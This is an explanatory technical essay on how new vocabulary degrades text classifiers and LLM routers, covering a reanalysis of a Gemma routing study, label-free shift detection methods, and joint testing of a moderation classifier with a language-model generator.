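Results in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (Garg and Sagtani, 2026) seem to show that unfamiliar medical terms mislead a router. The router chose the right model for 78.7% of requests like those in its training data, but for only 39.2% of the questions in MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions.

The router chose between four sizes of Google's Gemma 4. For each request, the right choice was the smallest model whose answer another language model had judged correct and complete. The team trained three kinds of router on 12,000 requests from Alpaca, a collection of short instructions, and tested them on 3,000 others. Two used 13 simple features of the text, such as its length and punctuation. The third was DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, which takes the words themselves as input.

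All three routers had learned almost nothing except to send practically every request to the smallest model. That model was the right choice for 79.3% of the test requests, and the routers' accuracies were between 79.27% and 79.40%. Replacing the features with random numbers gave an accuracy of 79.30%, and so did shuffling the training labels.

Always choosing the smallest model would also reproduce the fall on medical questions. It answered 38.1% of them correctly and completely, and at least one of the four models did so for 97.0%. If the accuracy leaves out questions that no model could answer, always choosing the smallest is right for 38.1/97.0, or 39.3%. The same calculation works for MMLU:

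| Test requests | Always the smallest model (%) | Router (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 79.3 | 78.7 |
| MMLU | 53.3 | 54.1 |
| MedQA | 39.3 | 39.2 |

The medical terms therefore can't have caused the fall, because a program that didn't use the question at all would have lost just as much. The proportion of requests that the smallest model could handle changed, and this is the part of a label shift that affects a router that always gives the same answer.

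Garg and Sagtani also report 621 requests sent to a model that was too weak and only one sent to a model that was too strong. These errors seem to come from the Alpaca test, not the medical questions, because 622 errors in 3,000 requests is an accuracy of 79.27%, exactly that of the simplest router, whereas 39.2% on MedQA's 10,000 questions would mean thousands of errors. Always choosing the smallest model would have made 621 errors on the Alpaca test, all by choosing a model that was too weak. The router apparently made one more error by choosing a larger model when it shouldn't have.

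Text length can't have had much influence on the router's final choices, although a feature analysis ranked it as the most important feature and Garg and Sagtani describe the router as sorting requests by length instead of difficulty. Removing the length features barely changed the router's accuracy. MedQA questions are also about eight times as long as Alpaca requests, yet the router's accuracy on them was the same as if it had always chosen the smallest model.

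It is less clear whether a better router could have learned the task. Garg and Sagtani trained one more classifier with extra weight on the rarer choices, and its accuracy fell to 41.6%. For the four model sizes, from smallest to largest, it picked the right model for 47%, 13%, 9% and 55% of the requests that needed that size. The average is 31%, not far above the 25% that random choice would give, though they take the result as proof that the task is learnable. DistilBERT could represent the words in the requests but did hardly better than the routers that couldn't. Short instructions may not contain much information about which model will fail.

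The size of the fall also depends on how the answers are graded. The judge was another language model, and a length limit had cut off 57% of the answers to medical questions. The team therefore also compared the chosen option with the answer key, leaving out answers from which they couldn't extract an option. By this measure, the smallest model was right on 42.9% of the medical questions and the largest on 83.3%. The smallest model would then have been the right choice for at most about 52% of the questions that some model could answer, instead of 39%. The router trained only on Alpaca, so the judge's errors on exam questions could only have affected its test scores, though Garg and Sagtani argue that they also distorted what it learned.

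Sending every medical question to the smallest model would harm users whatever the cause, because that model answers only about half as many questions correctly as the largest. When asked which supplement a five-day-old breastfed boy needs, the smallest model answered "Rickets", the disease that the supplement prevents. The two largest models answered correctly.

A router can also become outdated when the operator changes the available models, even if users' wording stays the same. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, answered 66.7% of the medical questions to the judge's satisfaction, compared with 38.1% for the smallest Gemma. If an operator replaced that Gemma model with Llama, many questions would no longer need a larger model.

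Garg and Sagtani recommend a separate classifier that recognises medical questions and sends them to the second-largest model by default, but they haven't tested this. That model answered 78.4% of the medical questions correctly by the answer key, and its typical response took about a quarter as long as the largest model's. Such a classifier would depend on medical terms, so unlike the routers in the study, it could fail on a question because a drug's name is new to it.

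## Detecting a vocabulary shift without labels

Correct labels for new text usually arrive late or not at all. A company may never find out which requests its router sent to the wrong model. Operators therefore compare recent text with a reference sample from around the time of training. They can compare the raw words, the intermediate numbers the classifier computes from them, or the classifier's outputs. Raw words contain the most information about new vocabulary, while outputs are closer to the decisions that matter.

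### Counting raw words

The simplest monitor tracks the out-of-vocabulary (OOV) rate, the share of words missing from the classifier's vocabulary. The reference rate has to come from held-out text. If the vocabulary includes every training word, the training text has an OOV rate of zero, and any new text will seem to have shifted.

Suppose held-out text has an OOV rate of 2%, counting every occurrence of a word, and a week of new comments contains 80,000 words. If words occurred independently, the standard error of the weekly rate would be 0.05 percentage points, so 2.3% would be a clear change. But words cluster, since one thread can repeat a new nickname hundreds of times, so the variation between ordinary past weeks is a better guide than this standard error.

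The OOV rate doesn't show which words raised it, and most unknown strings are not real new words, as Lee and colleagues found in Korean newspapers. A ranked list of newly frequent words is often more useful. The ranking divides each word's share of recent text by its share of the reference text, after adding a small constant to every count to avoid dividing by zero. Counting authors instead of occurrences stops one person from pushing a word up the list by repeating it. Unlike the OOV rate, the list can also reveal an old word that has become popular in a new sense, but only if the word's frequency changes.

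A single number for the whole vocabulary is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Let P(w) be the share of word w in the reference text, Q(w) its share in the recent text, and M(w) the average of the two. Then

JSD = ½ Σ P(w) log₂(P(w)/M(w)) + ½ Σ Q(w) log₂(Q(w)/M(w)),

where the sums run over all words and a word with a share of zero adds nothing to its sum. The result is 0 if the proportions are identical and 1 if the texts have no words in common. It stays finite when a word occurs in only one of the texts, as every new word does. Its square root is a true distance, and some software libraries return the root instead.

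If a new word makes up 1% of recent text and the other words keep their relative proportions, the divergence is 0.005. But two samples from an unchanged source differ by chance. With 3,000 distinct words and 100,000 occurrences in each sample, the average divergence from chance alone is 0.011 by a standard approximation, more than twice the effect of the new word. The operator should therefore compare the divergence with its usual value for two samples of that size from the same period, not with zero.

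Counting a tokenizer's pieces instead of whole words can hide new words. A byte-level tokenizer keeps the OOV rate at zero, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence changes less than it does for whole words. Suppose "zorb" makes up 0.1% of recent words, and the tokenizer splits it into "z", "or" and "b", each of which already made up 0.5% of all pieces. The divergence is 0.0005 over whole words but only about 0.0001 over pieces, because three common pieces have each become slightly more common.

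The average number of pieces per word also rises, but the emoji and slang experiment suggests that this is a weak signal. A monitor can avoid the problem by splitting the raw text at spaces and punctuation before tokenization. Chinese and other languages written without spaces need a separate program to find the words, which can also make mistakes on new words.

### Texts with the same encoding

A monitor that receives only encoded text cannot distinguish between texts that have the same encoding. Let e be the encoder and D any detector that receives only the encoder's output. If e(x) = e(x′) for two texts x and x′, then D(e(x)) = D(e(x′)).

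If the language changes but the distribution of encoded texts stays the same, a detector that examines the encoded texts is exactly as likely to raise an alarm after the change as before it. A detector with a 5% false alarm rate will therefore detect the change 5% of the time, however many texts it examines. The classifier computes all its later results, including its outputs, from the encoded texts, so a detector that examines those results has the same limitation.

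In *Failing Loudly*, a comparison of shift detectors, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) acknowledge that a shift can disappear when many inputs share one representation. They suspect this is extremely unlikely unless someone causes it deliberately. That may be true of the images they studied, but it is less reassuring for comment moderation, because a word-count encoder drops every new word by design and some users coin words to get past a filter.

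Dropped words may still be detectable indirectly, through a lower average number of counted words per message. If people write "zorb" where they used to write a known insult, each such message has one fewer counted word. If messages average 20 counted words and one in ten now loses a word, the average falls to 19.9. That change is small, and people writing shorter messages could also cause it. If people add "zorb" without replacing a known word, the average doesn't change. A rise in empty rows would be a clearer warning. The most reliable method is to have the encoder record how many words it drops, which measures the OOV rate directly.

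### Comparing internal representations

A two-sample test estimates how likely a difference at least as large as the one observed would be if both samples came from the same source. This probability is the p-value, and a value below 0.05 usually triggers an alarm. When each text is represented by one number, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares the share of numbers at or below each value in the two samples and uses the largest difference. Internal representations contain many numbers per text, so a common approach is to run one KS test for each and apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. With 3,000 word-count columns, at least one column must then have a p-value below 0.000017 to trigger an alarm.

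Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares a sample of training texts with a sample of deployment texts, using all the numbers that represent each text at once. It takes the average similarity between texts within each sample, adds the two averages, and subtracts twice the average similarity between texts from different samples. If the samples come from the same source, the result is close to zero.

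*ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) proposes a test based on nearest neighbours. The test turns each text into a vector, pools the reference and recent samples, and counts the reference texts whose nearest neighbour is another reference text. With 100 texts in each sample and no shift, the expected count is 100 × 99/199, or about 50. If the recent texts have moved to a different region of the vector space, the count rises towards 100.

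Zakharov and colleagues compared research abstracts written by people with abstracts written by GPT-4. Most of the tests they tried, including their own, detected the difference reliably at moderate sample sizes. However, the false alarm rate of their test could differ from the intended 5% when they calculated p-values from a large-sample formula. They corrected this by shuffling, in which a program repeatedly reassigns the labels "reference" and "recent" at random, recomputes the count, and records how often it is at least as high as the real count.

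This is evidence that a general text embedding can reveal a change in the source of a text. It is weaker evidence that an embedding can reveal new words, because the experiment replaced every human abstract with a machine-written one, whereas a new insult may occur in one message in a hundred. A separate embedding model may represent words the classifier drops, but it has blind spots of its own.

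### Black box shift detection

Some methods need only the classifier's predictions. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, show how to estimate a change in the class proportions without new labels. They assume that the shift is a pure label shift, in which the distribution of texts within each class stays the same, and that every class in the new text occurs in the training data.

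For a classifier that flags abusive messages, let a be the share of messages that are abusive, h the share of abusive messages it flags (the hit rate), and r the share of harmless messages it flags (the false alarm rate). The share of all messages it flags is then

f = h·a + r·(1 − a), which gives a = (f − r)/(h − r).

The operator measures h and r once, on labelled held-out text. If the texts within each class stay the same, so do h and r, and the operator can calculate the abuse rate a from the flagged share f. The formula fails only when h equals r, meaning the classifier flags the same share of abusive messages as harmless ones.

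With more than two classes, a confusion matrix C replaces h and r. Its entry C(i, j) is the share of held-out texts that the classifier puts in class i and that belong to class j. Let μ(i) be the share of new texts it puts in class i, and let w(j) be the new proportion of class j divided by the old one. Then μ = C·w, so w = C⁻¹·μ if C has an inverse.

The equation also gives a test for shift. Under the assumption, the class proportions have changed if and only if the proportions of predicted labels have changed. Operators can therefore compare the classifier's old and new predictions, which they already have. Lipton and colleagues tried this on images of handwritten digits, removing some of the fives from the classifier's data but not from the test images. When they removed half of the fives, their test detected the difference more often than a kernel test related to MMD that compared the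 images directly. Their test also worked better when the classifier was better trained.

New words break the assumption, because abusive messages no longer look as they did in training. Suppose 10% of messages are abusive, the hit rate is 80%, and the false alarm rate is 10%. The classifier flags 0.8 × 10% + 0.1 × 90% = 17% of messages. If new insults cut the hit rate to 45%, the classifier flags 4.5% + 9% = 13.5%. The formula still uses the old hit rate, so it gives an estimate of (13.5 − 10)/(80 − 10) = 5% abuse, although the true figure is still 10%. The last row of the table adds a case where abuse doubles at the same time.

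| Situation | Abusive (%) | Hit rate (%) | Flagged (%) | Estimated abuse (%) | Missed abuse (% of all messages) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new words | 10 | 80 | 17 | 10 | 2 |
| New words | 10 | 45 | 13.5 | 5 | 5.5 |
| New words and twice as much abuse | 20 | 45 | 17 | 10 | 11 |

In the second row, a test on predicted labels can raise an alarm, but an operator who trusts the estimate will take it as good news. With 1,000 messages from before the change and 1,000 from after, a standard test at the 5% level would detect the fall from 17% to 13.5% only about 59% of the time. In the third row, the flagged share is the same as before the change, so the test has nothing to detect, even though the classifier misses more than five times as much abuse.

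Retraining the classifier based on the wrong estimate can make it worse. Lipton and colleagues propose weighting each class during retraining by its estimated new proportion divided by its old one. Here, abusive examples would get a weight of 0.5 and harmless ones 1.06, so the new classifier would be less likely to flag any given text.

They also suggest checking the assumption by weighting the training examples in this way and testing whether they then resemble the new texts. This check can also fail because of the blind spot. Suppose half of the abusive messages now use only new insults, which the encoder drops, so these messages are encoded just like harmless ones. The classifier flags 80% of the other half and 10% of these, which gives the hit rate of 45%. Once encoded, the new messages look exactly as they would if 5% were abusive, so the check detects no problem.

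### Results on images and tables

Rabanser and colleagues compared detectors on two datasets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs of objects). They simulated ten kinds of shift, including noise, rotation and the removal of one class, and usually varied both the strength of the shift and the share of images affected. They tested each detector on between 10 and 10,000 images from the shifted data.

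Some detectors used the raw pixels, and others first reduced each image to fewer numbers. For this they tried standard compression methods, networks with random weights, and the probabilities or predicted class from an ordinary image classifier. They also trained a domain classifier, which learns to tell old images from new ones. If it does better than chance on images held back from its training, the data have changed. The table gives the percentage of simulated shifts that some of the combinations detected:

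| Input to the test | Test | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities | KS | 19 | 47 | 70 | 79 |
| Raw pixels | KS | 3 | 36 | 54 | 72 |
| Network with random weights | KS | 12 | 33 | 56 | 77 |
| Network with random weights | MMD | 20 | 43 | 61 | – |
| Predicted class | Chi-squared | 3 | 22 | 46 | 57 |
| Domain classifier | Binomial | 1 | 21 | 51 | 67 |

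KS tests on the class probabilities detected shift best overall. They did much better than a test on the predicted classes, probably because the probabilities can change without changing the predicted class. A monitor should therefore store the probabilities as well as the predicted classes.

Shifts that affected few images were hard to detect. When a shift affected 10% of the images, the KS tests on probabilities detected it 25% of the time with 100 images and 54% of the time with 1,000. When it affected every image, the rates were 64% and 84%. A new word may occur in far fewer than 10% of messages, so a test on outputs could need a very large sample to detect it.

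This evidence comes only from images, and Rabanser and colleagues list language as future work. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), a paper on e-commerce data, reports reproducing the KS and MMD results. The reproduction used the same kind of image data, so it supports the original figures but doesn't show whether the results extend to text.

The ranking did not hold for tabular data. *Ensembling Shift Detectors* (Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt, 2021) tested detectors on 21 datasets, including census and credit card records. With 1,000 samples, KS tests on the input columns were 69% accurate, compared with 54% for tests on the class probabilities. Tests on the probabilities were better at detecting changes in class proportions, but tests on the columns were much better at detecting changes in which records were sampled. Combining the two raised accuracy to 75%.

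Part of that gain may come from a better threshold, which only the combined detector had. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt split the reference data at random 100 times, tested the halves against each other, and set the threshold so that 5% of these comparisons would raise an alarm. For collections with two classes, the average threshold on the p-value was 0.089, while the Bonferroni correction would have set it at 0.025. The correction is needlessly strict for two classes, because their probabilities always add up to one and testing both gives the same result twice. Random splits could also be used to set the threshold for text classifiers with two classes.

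Tests on outputs also became weaker as the classifier got worse. When Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt replaced a growing share of the classifier's predictions with random ones, the test detected fewer shifts. This is a problem for vocabulary monitoring because new words make the classifier worse. In the moderation example, a rise in abuse from 10% to 20% would normally raise the flagged share by 7 points, but only by 3.5 points once the hit rate has fallen to 45%.

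### Windows and continuous monitoring

A deployed classifier receives text continuously, so a monitor usually examines the most recent window of inputs. A longer window gives more precise figures but takes longer to reflect a change. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2022) describes a detector designed for short windows. The detector chooses ten confidence thresholds and uses the reference data to calculate the lowest share of inputs that should normally exceed each one. It raises an alarm if too few inputs in a new window exceed the thresholds.

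On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, this detector performed best with short and medium windows. With 50 images and one common classifier, it separated shifted from normal windows with an AUROC of 95%, compared with 87% for KS tests on the class probabilities. The KS tests did very well from about 500 images. The detector also needs far less memory and computation, because it stores ten pairs of numbers instead of the reference data. In a simulation with a million reference images, each check took less than a thousandth of a second, compared with 95 seconds for the KS tests.

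But the detector responds only to a fall in confidence, and dropping a word can raise confidence, as it did with the newly coined insult in the logistic regression example. An influx of such comments would raise the share of confident predictions without triggering the detector.

Repeated testing also causes false alarms. A monitor that tests daily at the 5% level has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days if the tests are independent. Continuous monitors therefore often control the average run length, which is the average number of inputs before a false alarm.

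Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, do this while allowing the monitor to learn what has changed. Before each new text arrives, the monitor uses the earlier ones to choose a scoring function that should give higher scores after a shift. The return r is the new text's score minus the average score of a fixed calibration set, which plays no part in choosing the function. The monitor then updates its evidence M with

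M(new) = (1 + M(old)) × (1 + λr),

where λ is a small constant that sets the size of the bet. The added 1 starts a new bet with each text, because the shift could begin at any time.

If every return is zero, M grows by one per text and reaches a threshold of 1,000 after 1,000 texts. If a shift makes λr equal to 0.05 for every text from the start, M reaches the threshold after 80 texts. Zhou and colleagues prove that, with a large enough calibration set and a threshold of 1,000, a false alarm takes at least about 1,000 texts on average. In their experiments, 30 calibration texts were enough.

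In one experiment, researchers raised the share of restaurant reviews in a stream that mentioned ambiance from 52% to 88%. Monitors that adapted their scoring function detected the change sooner than those with a fixed one. The fastest used a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to propose yes/no questions about the reviews, and it soon arrived at one about ambiance. One monitor with a fixed scoring function was slow even though the researchers had given it sample texts about ambiance.

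This experiment is the most relevant evidence for text streams, but it concerns a familiar subject that became more common, so it doesn't show whether the monitor would detect a word newer than the language model behind it. The monitor reads the raw text, so it wouldn't be limited to the words in a classifier's vocabulary.

### When an alarm matters

A monitor can detect a real change that does not matter. More reviews about ambiance would trigger an alarm even if the classifier handled them perfectly, as would a surge of newspaper comments about a football tournament or an election. On a large platform, even tiny changes are statistically significant: with a million messages in each sample, a rise in the flagged share from 17.0% to 17.3% would be far outside the range of chance. An alarm there should therefore require a minimum size of change as well as a low p-value.

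Some changes are improvements. Zhou and colleagues also monitored clinical notes drafted by an AI system at a university hospital, before and after a known update. Their monitors detected the change, and the monitors' questions indicated that doctors needed to restructure the drafts or remove redundant text less often after the update. Many of the doctors reported that the notes had improved.

Rabanser and colleagues detected an unintended difference between the standard training and test images of MNIST, apparently because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. The difference did not harm the classifier. Nor did a clear shift in another collection, where the training photographs showed objects from one side and the test photographs showed them from the other.

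A classifier can also become less accurate without triggering an alarm, because comparing texts or predictions cannot reveal a pure concept shift, such as moderators becoming stricter.

Finding out whether a shift is harmful requires labels for some of the new data. Rabanser and colleagues propose labelling the examples that a domain classifier most confidently identifies as new, then checking the original classifier's accuracy on them. They report needing one label for every 100 to 1,000 samples. For vocabulary shift, the domain classifier should use the raw words, because one that uses the encoded text can't pick out messages by the words the encoder drops. The selected messages are chosen for being unusual, so the error rate on them isn't the error rate on all the new data.

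Labeling a random sample of messages can distinguish a drop in abuse from a drop in the classifier's hit rate, but the sample has to include messages that the classifier didn't flag. In the moderation example, the flagged share fell to 13.5%, which could mean that abuse had halved or that new words had cut the hit rate. These are hard to tell apart if moderators label only flagged messages, because 33% would be abusive if new words had cut the hit rate and 30% if abuse had halved. If they label 500 random messages that the classifier didn't flag, they can expect about 32 abusive ones if new words had cut the hit rate and about 6 if abuse had halved.

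## Testing the classifier and the generator together

Developers often test a classifier and a language model separately, then multiply their error rates to estimate how often both will fail. The estimate is right only if the failures are independent. A new word can make both components fail on the same message, so the true rate may be much higher.

Suppose a chat service uses a classifier to block abusive messages, and a language model answers the rest. The model should refuse to go along with abuse, so harm occurs only if the classifier misses a message and the model then mishandles it. The developers give each component the same 1,000 abusive messages, half of which contain a new word:

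| Messages | Number | Classifier misses | Generator mishandles | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar words only | 500 | 20% | 10% | 10 |
| With a new word | 500 | 90% | 40% | 180 |
| All | 1,000 | 55% | 25% | 190 |

Multiplying the average failure rates, 55% and 25%, predicts about 138 joint failures in 1,000 messages instead of 190. The difference is the covariance, which measures how much the two kinds of failure tend to occur together. If q is the share of messages with a new word, the covariance here is q(1 − q) × (0.9 − 0.2) × (0.4 − 0.1). With q = 0.5 this is 0.0525, or about 52 messages in 1,000. If only 10% of the messages had a new word, there would be 54 joint failures, and multiplying the new average rates would predict 35.

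The figure of 190 assumes that failures are independent within each half, which may not be true either, since some new words are harder than others. Even without that assumption, the failure rates limit the possible total. In the half with new words, the classifier misses 450 messages and the generator mishandles 200, so at least 150 must fail at both. The total across both halves must lie between 150 and 250, so the predicted 138 is impossible.

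Assuming independence instead overestimates failures when a system fails if either component fails. For example, a router has to choose a suitable model, and that model has to answer correctly. With the same rates, 610 messages would have at least one failure, while independence predicts about 662. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, prove both results for any two components whose failures are positively correlated.

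### How often failures coincide

Bhardwaj and colleagues also measured such correlations in 18,000 tasks that one language model handed on to another. When both were copies of the same Mistral model, they both failed 90% of the tasks that at least one of them failed. Some of this overlap may come from the first model handing on a bad result. The correlation was weaker when the second model was a different one, which suggests that shared weaknesses also contributed.

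Different methods can still fail on the same inputs. In *Harnessing Disagreement*, McDonnell, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested two conventional classifiers on 82,332 records of network traffic. Each was wrong on just under 20% of the records. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on 3.8% of the records, but both were wrong on 13.4%.

A classifier and a generator may fail together because some inputs are hard for both. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, had language models classify network traffic and then identify the type of attack. The correlation between failures at the two stages averaged 0.30, though it was near zero on some tasks. Li attributes the correlation to records that were hard at both stages, not to the use of one model for both. A word coined after a classifier and a generator were trained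 could likewise cause both to fail, even if different companies built them.

Li also shows that a scoring rule can create a correlation near 1. This happens when the first label determines which labels are possible at the second stage, because a wrong first label then makes the second one wrong too. Developers should therefore score the generator on its own output, even when the classifier is wrong.

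Failures don't always coincide. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three models read hazard codes from web pages about chemicals. If failures were independent, the two weaker models would have both failed in about three runs, but this happened at most once. The test covered only nine chemicals, and none of these four studies examined new words.

### A test with pairs of words

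The test starts by collecting recent words from live text and removing those that are common in the classifier's training data. Most of what remains is noise, as it was in the Korean newspapers. *From 124 Million Tokens to 1,021 Neologisms* (Rossini and van der Plas, 2026) started with 527 million Reddit posts, filtered out known words, misspellings, foreign words and strings that occurred fewer than 100 times, then used language models to classify the rest. Of the 1,021 candidates left, 599 (58.7%) were real neologisms. A moderation team would need a lower frequency threshold to catch a word in its first weeks. It would also have to add emoji and old words with new meanings by hand, because these filters remove both.

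The next step is to write pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as a known insult and a new one with the same meaning. People should check that both sentences deserve the same decision from the classifier. Invented words also help because no model can have learned them. *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media* (2026) used made-up slang in tweets about opioids to test whether language models could work out the meaning from context. The test set also needs harmless sentences with harmless new words, to reveal false alarms.

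Some pairs should swap one familiar word for another, as a control. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, replaced neutral words with other neutral words in tweets about airlines, which changed the predictions of five sentiment classifiers in 9% to 16% of the tests. If swapping in a new word changes 15% of decisions and swapping in a familiar one changes 10%, the word's newness probably accounts for only about 5 percentage points.

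A test that uses many different new words is better than one that uses many sentences about the same few. Tunctürk and colleagues had 267 usable answers from their models, but they caution that these came from only nine chemicals and were not independent. Similarly, a hundred sentences with "zorb" would show little about other new words.

Developers then run every sentence through the classifier alone, the generator alone and the whole pipeline. They should record the results for each sentence so they can count joint failures directly. They should also run each sentence several times, because a generator's answers can vary.

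Testers can find the cause of a failure by replacing the classifier's decision with the correct one and running the generator again. With a router, they send the question to the model that should have received it. If the answer is now right, the router's choice caused the failure. If it is still wrong, correcting the router won't be enough. Occasionally a right answer becomes wrong, which means the router's mistake had been hiding a fault in the other model.

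This replacement is less informative for a guard. The correct decision is to block the abusive message, so the generator never answers it, and all 190 joint failures disappear. A perfect generator would also remove them all, because each one required both errors. Comparing possible repairs is more useful. 50 joint failures would remain if the classifier's miss rate on new words fell to the 20% it has on familiar ones, and 55 would remain if the generator's error rate on new words fell to 10%.

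In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) used this kind of replacement on an image-captioning system. One component listed words for what was in the picture, another turned them into possible captions, and a third ranked the captions. Paid workers corrected each component's output in turn, and other workers rated the new captions. Correcting the word list raised the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 68.0%, and correcting the ranking raised it to 73.6%, although the system's designers had expected the word list to matter more than the ranking.

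Correcting a component doesn't always improve the captions. When workers corrected only the words for activities, the share of satisfactory captions fell slightly, to 57.1%, because the next component couldn't make sensible sentences from some of the corrected words. In another case, the word "guitar" was missing from the system's dictionary, so even correcting every component didn't produce a good caption.

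A limited search of preprints since June 2025 found no study that ran the paired-word test through a complete pipeline, whether the classifier was a guard, a router or a quality filter, though one may exist elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues tested only language models on new words, and Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested only hate speech classifiers. The size of the joint effect in real systems is therefore unknown, and the gap between 138 and 190 is only an illustration.

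### Repeating the tests after a change

Ribeiro and colleagues' method, called CheckList, offers a way to turn the word pairs into a permanent set of tests. It has three types:

- A minimum functionality test uses simple sentences with known labels, such as a plain insult that contains the new word.
- An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the output, such as replacing a known insult with a new one that means the same.
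- A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the output in a known direction. Adding a new insult to a friendly message should not lower its abuse score, for example.

The last two types don't require labels, because they compare outputs before and after a change. But a classifier that calls everything harmless passes every invariance test, so developers need labelled examples as well. Directional tests can reveal errors even when the words are familiar. When Ribeiro and colleagues added phrases such as "You are lame." to tweets, Google's commercial classifier rated the sentiment clearly more positive in 34.6% of the tests. The classifiers they tested date from 2019, but the method doesn't depend on a particular model. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) adapts the method's text changes, such as typing errors and synonyms, to large language models.

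Before an update, the operator can also replay recent traffic through the old and new versions of the pipeline. People then examine the cases where the results differ. This requires storing the original text of messages, not the encoded version. Replay shows how common a problem is in real use, unlike the word pairs, which deliberately contain many new words. It can't reveal errors that both versions make, so labelled tests are still needed. In a conversation, replay is reliable only up to the first changed answer, because the user might have replied differently to the new one.

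A change to any component is a reason to repeat both kinds of test. A new tokenizer can split words differently, so a classifier trained on the old pieces may need retraining. A new classifier changes which messages reach the generator, even if the generator stays the same. A new generator may mishandle messages that the old one refused, which would make the classifier's existing misses more harmful.

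The provider of a hosted language model can also change it without telling customers. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes that customers write down the behaviour they require, test each area of risk separately, and hold back an update that fails in any area. Separate scores are important for new words because an average can hide failures on them. If new words occur in 2% of abusive messages and the miss rate on those messages rises from 20% to 90%, the overall miss rate rises by only 1.4 percentage points.

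The evidence for this proposal is thin. Chishti and colleagues ran 25 programming prompts by hand on seven Claude models, three to five times each. Database and login code stayed stable between models, but tasks that required a strict output format did not, which supports separate scores. One function passed all its tests with Claude Sonnet 4 and failed one of them the next day. The team suspects an unannounced change, but the failure may have been chance, since identical prompts also passed in some runs and failed in others. The trial did not cover classifiers or new words.

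*Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops* (Hafez, Nazeri and Wei, 2026) proposes using logged messages to monitor the links between calls. One measure checks whether the output of one step reaches the next step as intended. The other estimates how much a message helps predict the next one when the previous message is already known. This second measure fell by 87% to 92% when the researchers replaced messages with others from the same conversation, so it responds to broken links, at least in conversations long enough to measure.

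Hafez and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown the measures can detect faults in a live system. Their logs contained no known faults, and all 58 conversations between a person and a language model came from one author. The approach can also miss faults caused by vocabulary shift. If a classifier drops a new insult and passes on the label "harmless", the label arrives as sent, so the check on the link detects no fault.

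### Choosing a response to a failed test

The best response depends on how much harm an error does and how quickly the operator has to act. The table shows the number of joint failures among the 1,000 abusive messages, assuming the response works perfectly on the new words.

| Response | Joint failures left | Main cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the classifier | 50 | Labelled examples and a full round of tests | New errors on familiar text |
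| Replace new words with familiar ones for both components | 20 | Keeping a word list up to date | A wrong replacement misleads both components |
| Abstain when a message has a listed new word | 10 | Harmless messages go unanswered | Words missing from the list |
| Send such messages to a person | 10 | Reviewers' time | Delays and reviewers' mistakes |

Retraining is slow, and Nushi and colleagues note that it often brings no significant improvement. But it is the best lasting fix when a word is common or its meaning depends on context. The count of 50 depends on the classifier becoming as good on new words as on familiar ones.

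Normalising the text is faster and easy to reverse, and it recovered most of the emoji loss in the sentence-comparison experiment. It is risky for a word such as "snowflake", which also has a harmless meaning. An operator could give the replacement only to the classifier and let the generator read the original. That would leave 50 joint failures, compared with 20 when both components receive the replacement, but a bad replacement would no longer mislead both. The coverage of the replacement list matters more than this choice. If the list contained the new words in only half of the new-word messages, 105 joint failures would remain even with replacement for both components.

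A system that abstains needs a reliable sign that the classifier may be wrong, and the classifier's own confidence may not provide one. Li tested a method that returns a set of labels meant to contain the right one with a chosen probability. On traffic from a different dataset, the sets never contained the right label, even where the classifier's first choice was right 78% of the time. Between 96% and 100% of the sets were empty. An operator could notice the empty sets, but a system that abstained on every one would rarely answer.

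Sending only disagreements to a person can also miss the most serious cases. McDonnell and colleagues' system used the more severe prediction whenever its two classifiers disagreed. Both classifiers had agreed in 90.6% of the cases where the system still underestimated a threat. An extra rule sent 5,590 uncertain cases to reviewers, who would catch about 390 of the 1,793 underestimates if they made no mistakes, or about one for every 14 reviews.

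When a guard screens for serious harm, it is probably worth paying people to review messages that contain a listed new word, and their decisions can become labels for retraining. A router can usually abstain more cheaply by sending questions with unfamiliar terms to the larger model, because the user still gets an answer and the operator pays only for the extra computation.
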